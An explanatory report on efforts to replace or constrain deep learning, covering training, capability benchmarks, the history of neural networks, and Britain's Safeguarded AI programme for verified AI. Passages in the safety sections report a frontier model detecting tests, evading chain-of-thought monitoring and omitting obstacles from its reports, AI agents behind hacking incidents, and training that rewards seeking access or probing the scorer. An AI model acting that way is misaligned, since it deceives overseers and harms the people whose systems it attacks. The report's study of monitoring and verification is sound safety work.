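# Replacing deep learning with other kinds of AI: research programmes, funding and the order of events

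## What it would mean to replace deep learning

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it instead of writing it. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the network makes few errors on data. Nearly every frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) is made this way, including the ones behind the chatbots and coding agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Some researchers think nobody can make such systems safe or reliable enough, and that they should be replaced with AI built differently. These researchers disagree a good deal about how to build the replacement, and several would keep neural networks as part of it.

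### How training works

A language model's weights are its adjustable numbers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output on. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are no better than chance.

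To improve them, engineers need a measure of how wrong the network is, which they call the loss. For a language model it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

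A network with a single weight shows the whole procedure. Suppose it predicts $wx$, the data contain the pair $x=2$, $y=6$, and $w$ starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is $2(wx-y)x = -16$. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, which changes the prediction to 3.6 and reduces the error to 5.76. With repeated steps, $w$ converges to 3.

Frontier models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a huge amount of human writing, and it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of argument because they help it predict. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and a human rater, a second network or an automatic check (such as running the code) scores the attempts. The weights then shift to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the simplest version, an answer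 $y$ to a prompt $x$ that earns reward $R$ leads to the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The formula includes the result of the attempt but not how the model reached it.

Anyone can see that the one-weight network multiplies by three, but nobody can read a network with billions of weights this way. A concept is usually spread over many weights, and a single weight takes part in many unrelated computations. Training doesn't make the weights easier to read either, because the loss depends only on the outputs. Two networks can reach the same loss on the same data and still behave differently on an input that neither was trained on. Developers therefore find out what a model does mostly by running it.

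### Four things one could replace

"Replacing deep learning" can mean changing the training objective, the network architecture, the deployed artefact or the use of gradient descent for learning. People who use the phrase often mean only one of these.

A developer can change the training objective without changing the network's architecture. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers that win approval or complete tasks. The developer could drop that stage and train the same network only to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence.

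A new architecture changes the structure of the model being trained. HOUDINI, a research system mentioned in the forum thread *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, is an example. It searches for short programs made of standard building blocks such as "map" (apply an operation to every item in a list) and "fold" (combine the items into one result), then turns the blocks into small trainable networks. Gradient descent still sets the weights. A person can see how the blocks fit together, though each block is still a neural network.

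The deployed artefact is whatever runs in operation. A railway might use a neural network to write a timetabling program, have engineers read and test it, and then install only the program.

The most radical change is to stop using gradient descent. Program synthesis, the search for a program that fits given examples or a specification (a precise statement of what a system must or must not do), can do this by enumeration. Given the examples [3,1,2] → [1,2,3] and [9,4] → [4,9], the search tries short combinations of basic operations until it finds "sort ascending". The resulting program is a few lines of code and has no weights.

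The table sorts the programmes by what they aim to change. AMI Labs is the company of Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning. Its learned world model is a network trained to predict how the network's surroundings will change.

| Programme | What it would replace | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, a British state programme for verified systems | Deployed artefact: a network with a machine-checked proof about its effects | Gradient descent, with frontier models as builders |
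| Scientist AI, a network trained only to predict | Training objective | Neural networks and gradient descent |
| AI built as readable, verified code | Deployed artefact: a program that people can read | Neural networks as authors of the code |
| AMI Labs | Architecture and training objective: a learned world model in place of a next-token predictor | Gradient descent |
| Program synthesis, in its pure form | Gradient descent itself | No part of the neural network |
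| Brain-like AI | Architecture, and in some proposals the learning rule | Learning from experience |

### The case for leaving

The oldest complaint about deep learning is that its models are opaque. In *We have no science of safe AI*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, Janků, Reddel and colleagues want models to be interpretable, correctable by their users and confined to set limits. They point out that makers of car electronics can set safety requirements by asking how severe a failure would be, how likely it is and how much control the driver would keep. They argue that developers of a general-purpose model lack the information to answer such questions, and that they can't base the requirements on the product's use, as is usual, because the same model can design aircraft and test drugs. They judge that human feedback training, capability tests and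 research into how networks work internally are all useful, but that none gives strong assurance.

The lack of guarantees is a separate objection, and would stand even if networks were somewhat easier to read. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the British programme, which the research agency ARIA funds, sets it out step by step. An evaluator picks a finite set of prompts $Q$, samples the model's answers and measures how often they are unsafe. If the rate is below some threshold $p$, the developer releases the model. Finding a problem this way proves that there is one. Finding none proves very little about prompts outside $Q$, and users also wrap models in software that calls them over and over, which opens up far more conditions than anyone can sample. Expert attackers search more cleverly, but they are few and cannot try everything. What Dalrymple would prefer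 has the form

$$\text{for every } C \in \mathcal{I}:\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. No amount of sampling establishes a statement about every member of an infinite family. It takes a proof, and a proof about physical harm needs a formal world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment that people can audit. The guarantee is then only as good as that description.

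Sampling has become weaker evidence since Dalrymple wrote. A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model of November 2026, showed more signs of distinguishing tests from real use ("evaluation awareness") than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports this in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

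The remaining worry is implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that a system acquires in training without its designers having specified it. Under the update rule above, if pursuing an intermediate aim such as getting more access or working out how the scorer works tends to raise the reward, training strengthens it, whatever the designers meant to teach. AI agents were behind several hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) dates a marked pick-up in the company's safety work to its response to one of them, the July incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These incidents make the worry more concrete but do not settle it, because developers deliberately train agents to pursue tasks, and an agent that breaks into a computer may be pursuing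 an assigned task with too few limits rather than a goal of its own.

No single kind of replacement solves all of these problems. A network trained only to predict may be less likely to develop unplanned goals, but it is just as hard to interpret as current networks. A new architecture comes with no guarantees unless someone proves them. Readable code reduces opacity, at least while the program is short enough for people to read.

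### The case for staying

Deep learning works, and no other method works on nearly as wide a range of tasks. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are the company's claims about its own product, but there is a sizeable record of useful results behind them. Giving up deep learning would mean giving up those results, including whatever help the models could give to safety research.

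A further advantage is that models pretrained on human text learn human concepts along with grammar. A user can ask in ordinary English for a "polite" letter or a "fair" division of chores and get roughly that without formally defining either word. A system built from explicit rules needs someone to write those definitions. Dalrymple, who wants proofs, acknowledges the same difficulty in describing the world at large. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the outside world is endlessly complex and that people should build in only the methods for capturing it, so his plan has frontier models draft the mathematical descriptions for human experts to check. Understanding what people mean by "fair" does not make a model act fairly, but it removes one of the hardest parts of telling a machine what one wants.

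Defenders also dispute that the alternatives are easier to interpret. The first reply in the neuro-symbolic thread links to an essay arguing that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than logic. On this view, small rule-based systems look transparent because people chose the rules and gave them English names. A system that learned ten million rules from data would have no such names, and would be about as hard to understand as a network's weights. Another participant says we know of no neuro-symbolic architecture "meaningfully safer" than deep learning, but also calls the lack of safety research into such designs a big mistake. This is opinion on a forum, and the absence of a known safer design is weak evidence when so few people have looked for one. Still, someone who proposes a replacement on grounds of safety has to show that it is safer.

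Networks can also be inspected in ways that people and institutions cannot. A developer has every weight and can record every intermediate number, run the same input a thousand times, and change one component to see what happens. Many current models also write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer. This is easier to inspect, and a second model can read it and flag problems.

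Trust in models' written reasoning has fallen during 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, if it doesn't already. He accepts that, for now, a monitor that sees both the reasoning and the actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

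A model can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, most of which require an answer after a single pass through the network. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The suite has too few long tasks to give more than a rough estimate of how long a task the model can do this way. If a model can do a task without written reasoning, any reasoning it does write need not reveal anything. In late 2026, signs of something bad in a model's written reasoning are decent evidence of a problem, but their absence is poor evidence that the model is safe. This is close to Dalrymple's complaint about tests.

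### What an alternative would have to match in late 2026

The capability gap is the difference between what an alternative can do and what frontier models can do at the same date. Two measures give a rough idea of what frontier models can do.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that models remain comparable after older tests become too easy. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score. Globaia's chart of the index shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new models arrive, so older values shift by a few points. It estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a team that took two years to match today's best model would then be 28 points behind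 the frontier, about the gap between Fable 5.2 and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

The other yardstick is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in a set, then fits a logistic curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

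The same multiple on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A young alternative's tenfold gain low on the scale could be mistaken for the start of rapid catching-up.

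METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note that measurement is difficult. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found that none of the model-designed evaluations were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

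Results from ordinary work are lower too. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from inside Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. In October 2026, agents working alone at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. By the October estimates, the tasks that agents complete half the time would take a person two to four hours or less, well under the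 benchmark horizons, but the success rate had also roughly doubled in seven months.

An alternative that aims to take over the whole market in late 2026 has to reach about 174 on the ECI, handle well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more, and finish nearly half of the messier jobs that take a few hours. Its price also has to compete with that of Fable 5.2, which charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The level it has to reach may also be rising faster than before. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. That estimate covers only one company, measured on its own version of the index, and Epoch's line for the whole frontier, which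 predates the November models, shows no acceleration.

Not every alternative needs to meet this standard. Dalrymple's programme aims to beat existing practice in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. He argues that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if that path took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. In his view, the capability gap can stay wide as long as the other developers agree to wait.

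### The sequencing problem

The sequencing problem is when an alternative to deep learning would arrive relative to the deployment of powerful neural networks, which determines whether anyone would have to wait, and for what. There are four possible orders. Developers could have the alternative ready before anyone deploys powerful networks, deploy the networks first and replace them later, or build the alternative with the networks' help, as Dalrymple intends to do. Or governments and companies could halt deep learning first and continue AI development only once an alternative exists.

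## How neural networks displaced earlier methods

Deep learning itself replaced earlier methods. Until the 2010s, most systems that recognised objects in photographs or translated text used other techniques. These were already deployed, and they stayed in use until neural networks had outperformed them. The ImageNet contest of 2012 and Google Translate's switch to neural networks in 2016 are examples of this shift.

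### Image recognition

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, was the basis of a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every team trained on the same roughly 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored all entries on the same held-out test set. A program had five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

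The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. They first computed measurements that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of a photograph. A fairly simple classifier then learned from the labels which measurements went with which category. These systems already learned from data, but mostly in the second stage.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned both stages together from raw pixels. It had 60 million parameters and trained for about a week on two graphics chips. According to ImageNet's official results, its error was 16.4% using only the supplied data and 15.3% with extra training images. The next three teams, each using its own version of the hand-designed approach, finished within a point of one another. The University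 of Tokyo came second with 26.2%, followed by teams with 27.0% and 27.1%. A later analysis by ImageNet found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly every category.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo (second) | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
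| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | Neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | Neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (winner) | Neural network | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% on the same task.

Most contestants switched to neural networks within a year. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of the 2013 entries used networks of AlexNet's general type. Oxford's team had relied on hand-designed features in 2012. For 2013, ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an Oxford entry similar to AlexNet and a more accurate one that combined such a network with a deeper version of the team's old method. Object detection, where a program must also find the object in the picture, changed more slowly. The 2013 detection winner still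 used hand-designed colour measurements and used a neural network only to rescore the results.

The teams replaced the architecture. The photographs, labels and scoring rule stayed the same, so nobody could attribute the ten-point gap to an easier test. The learning procedure also stayed partly the same, since Oxford had already trained its 2012 classifiers with a close relative of gradient descent.

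### Machine translation

Google Translate began in 2006 as a phrase-based system. It cut a sentence into fragments, looked each one up in a large table compiled from statistics, then applied rules to fix word endings and order. In a neural translator, one network turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, and another uses those lists to write the translation word by word. When Google switched to neural translation, it replaced both the architecture and the deployed system but kept the product, the ten years of translations it had collected and the ways of scoring quality.

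For years, neural translation performed worse than phrase-based translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons for this. The networks were slow, they handled rare words badly, and they sometimes left out part of the sentence. According to *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, in Communications of the ACM, Google's phrase-based system dominated the field until Kyunghyun Cho, then a postdoctoral researcher in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and others introduced neural systems in 2015.

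*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes Google Translate's move to neural networks. In February 2016, two members of Google's neural network group proposed the change to Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, who thought it might take three years. A month later, the old and neural systems were compared on English and French using BLEU, which scores how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The best scores for that pair were then in the high 20s, and engineers considered a gain of one point very good. The neural system scored seven points higher than the old one, whereas Hughes's team had gained less than half that in four years. Human raters, who graded translations from 0 to 6, scored the new system 0.4 higher on average, about as much as the old system had improved since it was introduced.

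In mid-March Hughes suspended all projects on the old system. The neural system that would replace it was still far from ready, because in February it had taken ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The old system went on serving users while more than 30 people worked on the new one. In September Google moved 10% of its Chinese-to-English users to the neural system without telling them. Le and Schuster (2016) announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that by 27 September it handled all Chinese-to-English traffic, some 18 million translations a day. It covered eight languages in November 2016 and 97 by August 2017, according to slides by the project's leader (Schuster (2017), *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*). Google replaced the old system language by language, which took about two years from the start of the project in September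 2015.

Google's headline claim was that the new system made 60% fewer translation errors. The figure does not come from a count of mistakes. The percentages that Wu and colleagues report match this calculation on the raters' scores:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{S_{\text{neural}} - S_{\text{phrase}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{phrase}}}$$

For Chinese to English, the phrase-based system scored 3.694, the neural system 4.263 and human translators 4.636, so the neural system closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators (0.569 of 0.942). Across six language directions, it closed between 58% and 87% of the gap. Raters scored 500 isolated and fairly simple sentences per language pair, and Wu and colleagues concede that the raters did not always fully understand them. The improvement was real, but these percentages measure progress towards the human score on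 easy material.

The neural networks' lead over phrase-based systems was also much smaller on public data than on Google's own. On a standard English-to-French benchmark, Google's best single network after ordinary training scored 38.95 BLEU, against 37.0 for a phrase-based system. Google's own collection of translations was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public sets, which probably explains much of why the lead was larger there. An outsider with only the public benchmark would have had much weaker evidence for switching to neural networks.

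### Who paid while the method was out of favour

The US Navy sponsored the Perceptron, an early neural network of the late 1950s that fell far short of its publicity. Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s and faded again. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that his side had lacked the computing power and data to prove its point. He kept insisting that a really big network would work, which he said "wasn't a very persuasive argument".

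Canadian public money sustained part of the work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments largely fund, supported Hinton after he moved to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a programme on neural computation under his leadership, with Yann LeCun and Bengio among the members. Interest also survived in psychology, where neural networks were still respected as models of the mind. The field was tiny, growing from a handful of academics to a few dozen in the five years to 2011.

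Corporate money followed the first good results. In 2011 Google's experimental laboratory, X, was funding a neural network project that still had fewer than ten people a year or two later. Once the translation team had its seven-point lead, it asked for 2,000 more graphics processors and had them in ten days. Translate earned very little, but Google paid for the processors partly because it needed good translation to compete in China and India. A rival to deep learning could also develop with modest public support until it wins a contest that companies care about. Neural networks relied on such support for several decades, though, and the older methods stayed in use throughout.

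### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan tried to speed up a change of method with a large national programme. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year plan to build machines for artificial intelligence. The government spent more than 50 billion yen, roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate, and the large electronics companies lent researchers.

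The project aimed to replace both computer hardware and the way people programmed it. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine searches for conclusions that follow from them. For example, it can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother from the facts "Aiko is Ken's mother" and "Ken is Yumi's father" and a rule that defines a grandmother. The project planned to run such searches on many processors at once, at 100 million to a billion logical steps per second, and to use them to build systems that could converse in ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge.

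The engineers built much of the hardware. By 1992 they had parallel machines with hundreds of processors and a working programming language for them. They did not produce the knowledgeable systems that could hold a conversation, and Japanese industry did not adopt the machines. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic offered little advantage. The ministry gave the software away, and a follow-on project adapted the language to run on standard workstations.

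Lack of money probably does not explain the Fifth Generation's failure, since few neural network researchers of the 1980s had a comparable budget. Its planners chose the method and hardware at the outset and committed to them for a decade, whereas CIFAR supported people who could change their approach. Hughes could also compare two translation systems on the same sentences before he committed his team, while the Fifth Generation had no existing product to beat. Its failure suggests that a programme can meet many of its engineering targets without replacing anything, but one case is weak evidence against public programmes in general.

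### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for such outcomes in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argues that over seventy years of AI research, the methods that make the best use of computing power have won in the end, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers like to build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a more general method based on search or learning overtakes it. His examples include Go, speech recognition, vision and chess, where deep search beat programs full of human strategy.

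Sutton's prediction for an alternative to deep learning depends on who supplies the knowledge. If experts must write the rules, the system should do well early, probably in a narrow field, and then stall. His argument is much weaker against schemes in which neural networks write the rules, and against program synthesis, because searching for programs is itself a way of using more computing power. He also does not say when hand-designed systems will be overtaken, which makes his claim hard to refute, since one that is still ahead after ten years may yet be overtaken. His claim is about capability, so even if he is right, the method that wins need not be safe.

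The ImageNet results fit Sutton's argument well. The best hand-designed systems had error rates between 25% and 29% for three years, while neural networks cut the rate from 16.4% to 2.25% in five. Japan's Fifth Generation project fits less well, because its designers relied on search and large amounts of computing power, as Sutton recommends, and still failed. A possible explanation is that people had to write the facts and rules, so faster processors could not give the machine more to reason about. That is plausible, but it narrows Sutton's lesson to say that extra computing power helps only if the method can turn it into better performance without much more human labour.

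The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People still design the architecture, and vision networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Google's experience with translation supports him. Le and Schuster say that neural translation needs fewer design choices than phrase-based translation, but the team still ran hundreds of experiments to decide such things as when to stop training. Two hand-set corrections, one for sentence length and one to discourage leaving words out, raised the network's BLEU score on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4.

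The same corrections also give Sutton's argument a little support. After further training by reinforcement learning, the corrections added only about 0.2 points, because the network had by then learned to cover the whole sentence. But human raters saw no benefit from that extra training, and Google left it out of its tests on production data. Brooks's reply accurately describes how engineers build these systems. It gives less support to hand-written knowledge of the subject itself, since Google's engineers mostly designed how the network learns and gave it no French grammar.

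The machine learning researcher Max Welling gave another reply to Sutton in 2019, arguing that learning needs examples as well as computing power, and that built-in knowledge matters where examples are scarce. Google's experience supports his argument, at least for the first few years. Its translations were still poor for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Malayalam, when *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reviewed the service four years after the switch.

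*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) offers a rival explanation. It sketches two curves of performance against data: one method is better when data are scarce, the other when they are plentiful. Sutton could accept the same picture with computing power on the horizontal axis. He thinks falling prices give everyone more computing power, and that the general method wins as a result. Dotan and Milli argue that the field also chose to compare methods where data and computing power are plentiful, and that each new adopter of deep learning brought more of the data, chips and software that networks need.

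The dates are evidence against self-reinforcement as an explanation for deep learning's first victories. Other methods had won the ImageNet contest in both years before AlexNet entered, and Hughes compared the new translator with his own team's product. Self-reinforcement better explains why almost everyone followed so quickly. Dotan and Milli have stronger support for their claim that researchers usually judged models by accuracy and gave less weight to robustness or interpretability. Neither top-5 error nor BLEU measures whether people can interpret a system or prove something about it, so the results of 2012 and 2016 don't show which method would win a contest that did.

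## Safeguarded AI: a state programme for verified systems

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British programme to build AI systems that people can prove are safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds ambitious and uncertain research, has run it since 2024. Under the original plan, a neural network would still make the decisions, but engineers would deploy it only with a mathematical proof that it stays within agreed limits. ARIA has since cancelled the machine learning award at the centre of the plan and turned to cybersecurity, largely because frontier models improved faster than the programme's founder expected.

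### How guaranteed safe AI works

The theory behind the programme is called "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three parts: a formal world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. It needs the world model to check a rule such as "don't cause a blackout", because it has to work out what the AI's output will do to the grid. A rule about a program's output alone, such as "return the list in ascending order", can be checked without one.

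A much simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Every five minutes, a controller changes how much electricity the power stations supply. Let $x_t$ be the surplus of supply over demand in megawatts, with a negative number for a shortage. The grid's reserves can absorb an imbalance of up to 500 megawatts in either direction, and beyond that some customers lose power. The world model is

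$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 100,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's change and $d_t$ is the change from everything else, such as people switching on kettles or clouds passing over solar panels. The model gives no probabilities for $d_t$, only limits. It adds that a power station fails without warning with a probability of at most one in a million per step. The specification is that the chance of an imbalance above 500 megawatts during a day must be at most one in a thousand.

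A neural network reads $x_t$ and proposes $u_t$. Suppose engineers can prove that whenever the imbalance is 200 megawatts or less, the network's change brings it to 100 or less. The rest of the grid can then add at most 100, so the imbalance is still no more than 200 at the next step, and the same holds for every later step. If the day starts with an imbalance of 200 or less, it never gets near 500 unless a power station fails. A day has 288 steps, so the chance of such a failure is at most $288 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 0.0003, which is within the limit. The proof covers every starting imbalance in the range and every possible sequence of disturbances.

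Proving the fact about the network takes most of the work. A verifier can split the range from −200 to 200 into narrow slices and calculate, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on the network's output for each slice. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the slice again. This is easy for a network with one input, but a network that reads thousands of measurements has too many combinations of slices to check. Verifiers then need cleverer methods, and for large networks they may find no proof.

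Engineers can instead check each action when the network proposes it. Suppose there is a surplus of 150 megawatts and the network proposes to cut supply by 20. That leaves 130, which a disturbance could raise to 230, so the verifier rejects the action and returns the disturbance that would break the rule. The network then proposes a cut of 120. The next imbalance would be between −70 and 130, so the verifier accepts. Dalrymple also wants a backup controller, with stronger guarantees and worse performance, for when the verifier cannot approve the main one. On this grid, the backup could be a fixed rule that cancels the whole imbalance with expensive gas turbines.

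### What people still have to trust

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds regardless of how the AI was produced, even if it remains uninterpretable. This approach to opacity differs from building a readable system because the network stays opaque and people rely on the proof.

They can do so because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, the factors 89 and 97 are enough to show that 8,633 is not prime. Anyone can multiply them to check, no matter who found them or how. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. In Dalrymple's plan, a powerful AI searches for certificates and a small, simple program checks them. People can verify this program by hand. If the AI produces a false proof, whether by mistake or to deceive, the proof fails the check.

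However, the checker does not test whether the world model and the specification are right, whether the sensors work, or whether the computer runs the same network that the engineers verified. If disturbances on the real grid can reach 300 megawatts, the grid is unsafe even though the proof above is correct. In her programme thesis of May 2026, which replaced Dalrymple's, Nora Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

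Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. If a controller provably meets its specification in the model, it does so in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

On the example grid, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives $0.9999^{288}$, or about 0.972, so there could be a nearly 3% chance each day that the proof does not apply. That is about a hundred times the 0.0003 risk that the proof itself allows for. To make the two risks equal, engineers would have to know that the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. Showing this with 95% confidence only by watching the grid would take about three million steps without an error, or more than 28 years. Engineers can do better by using what they know about power stations and demand.

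The word "guaranteed" also covers several strengths of evidence. It can mean a proof for all inputs or a firm upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with more computation, but it can still be wrong when someone has to act on it. After the programme's launch, Dalrymple widened it to include methods of this kind, on condition that they also search for the worst cases.

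### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

Dalrymple's founding thesis described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Frontier models would search for proofs, help experts write the world model and specification, and serve as the starting point for a more specialised network that is easier to verify.

He organised the funding around three claims he wanted to disprove: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI with proofs could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could. To address the first claim, ARIA funded 22 theory projects, at universities from Edinburgh to Tallinn and with several independent researchers. The teams were to develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and to produce a single definition of these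 languages, about as long as a dissertation. At least seven projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, while others, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, were still active.

For the competitive question, ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple wanted it to have excellent computer security and a board that could withhold a model or algorithm if publishing it was too risky. Other teams looked for users in energy, clinical trials and telecommunications. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful preparation, but it is still far from having a verified AI run a supply chain.

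The programme also had a diplomatic aim, to help rival developers agree to wait for AI with guarantees. Dalrymple guessed that people in the field expected such AI to take 30 more years of research and to yield 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He argued that developers with these expectations had no reason to cooperate. He hoped that a successful programme would shift the expectations to 13 years and 6%, just inside the limits at which he estimated rivals could rationally agree to wait.

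### Cancelling the machine learning award

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. It issued the final call in June 2025 but never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon come from the AI companies by default.

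The decision was quick. Dalrymple told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the agency's chief executive both agreed.

If companies were going to supply the same abilities anyway, £18 million was better spent on something they would not supply. But as well as funding technical progress, the award would have created an organisation outside the AI companies that understood this work and had a duty to weigh the public risks before releasing it, and better frontier models cannot replace such an organisation.

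ARIA next dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids. According to the programme's web page, the original plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which events had proved wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so if others can obtain powerful models without one, society also has to make the likely targets harder to attack. Around this time, Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director.

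Her thesis of May 2026 describes a substantially different programme.

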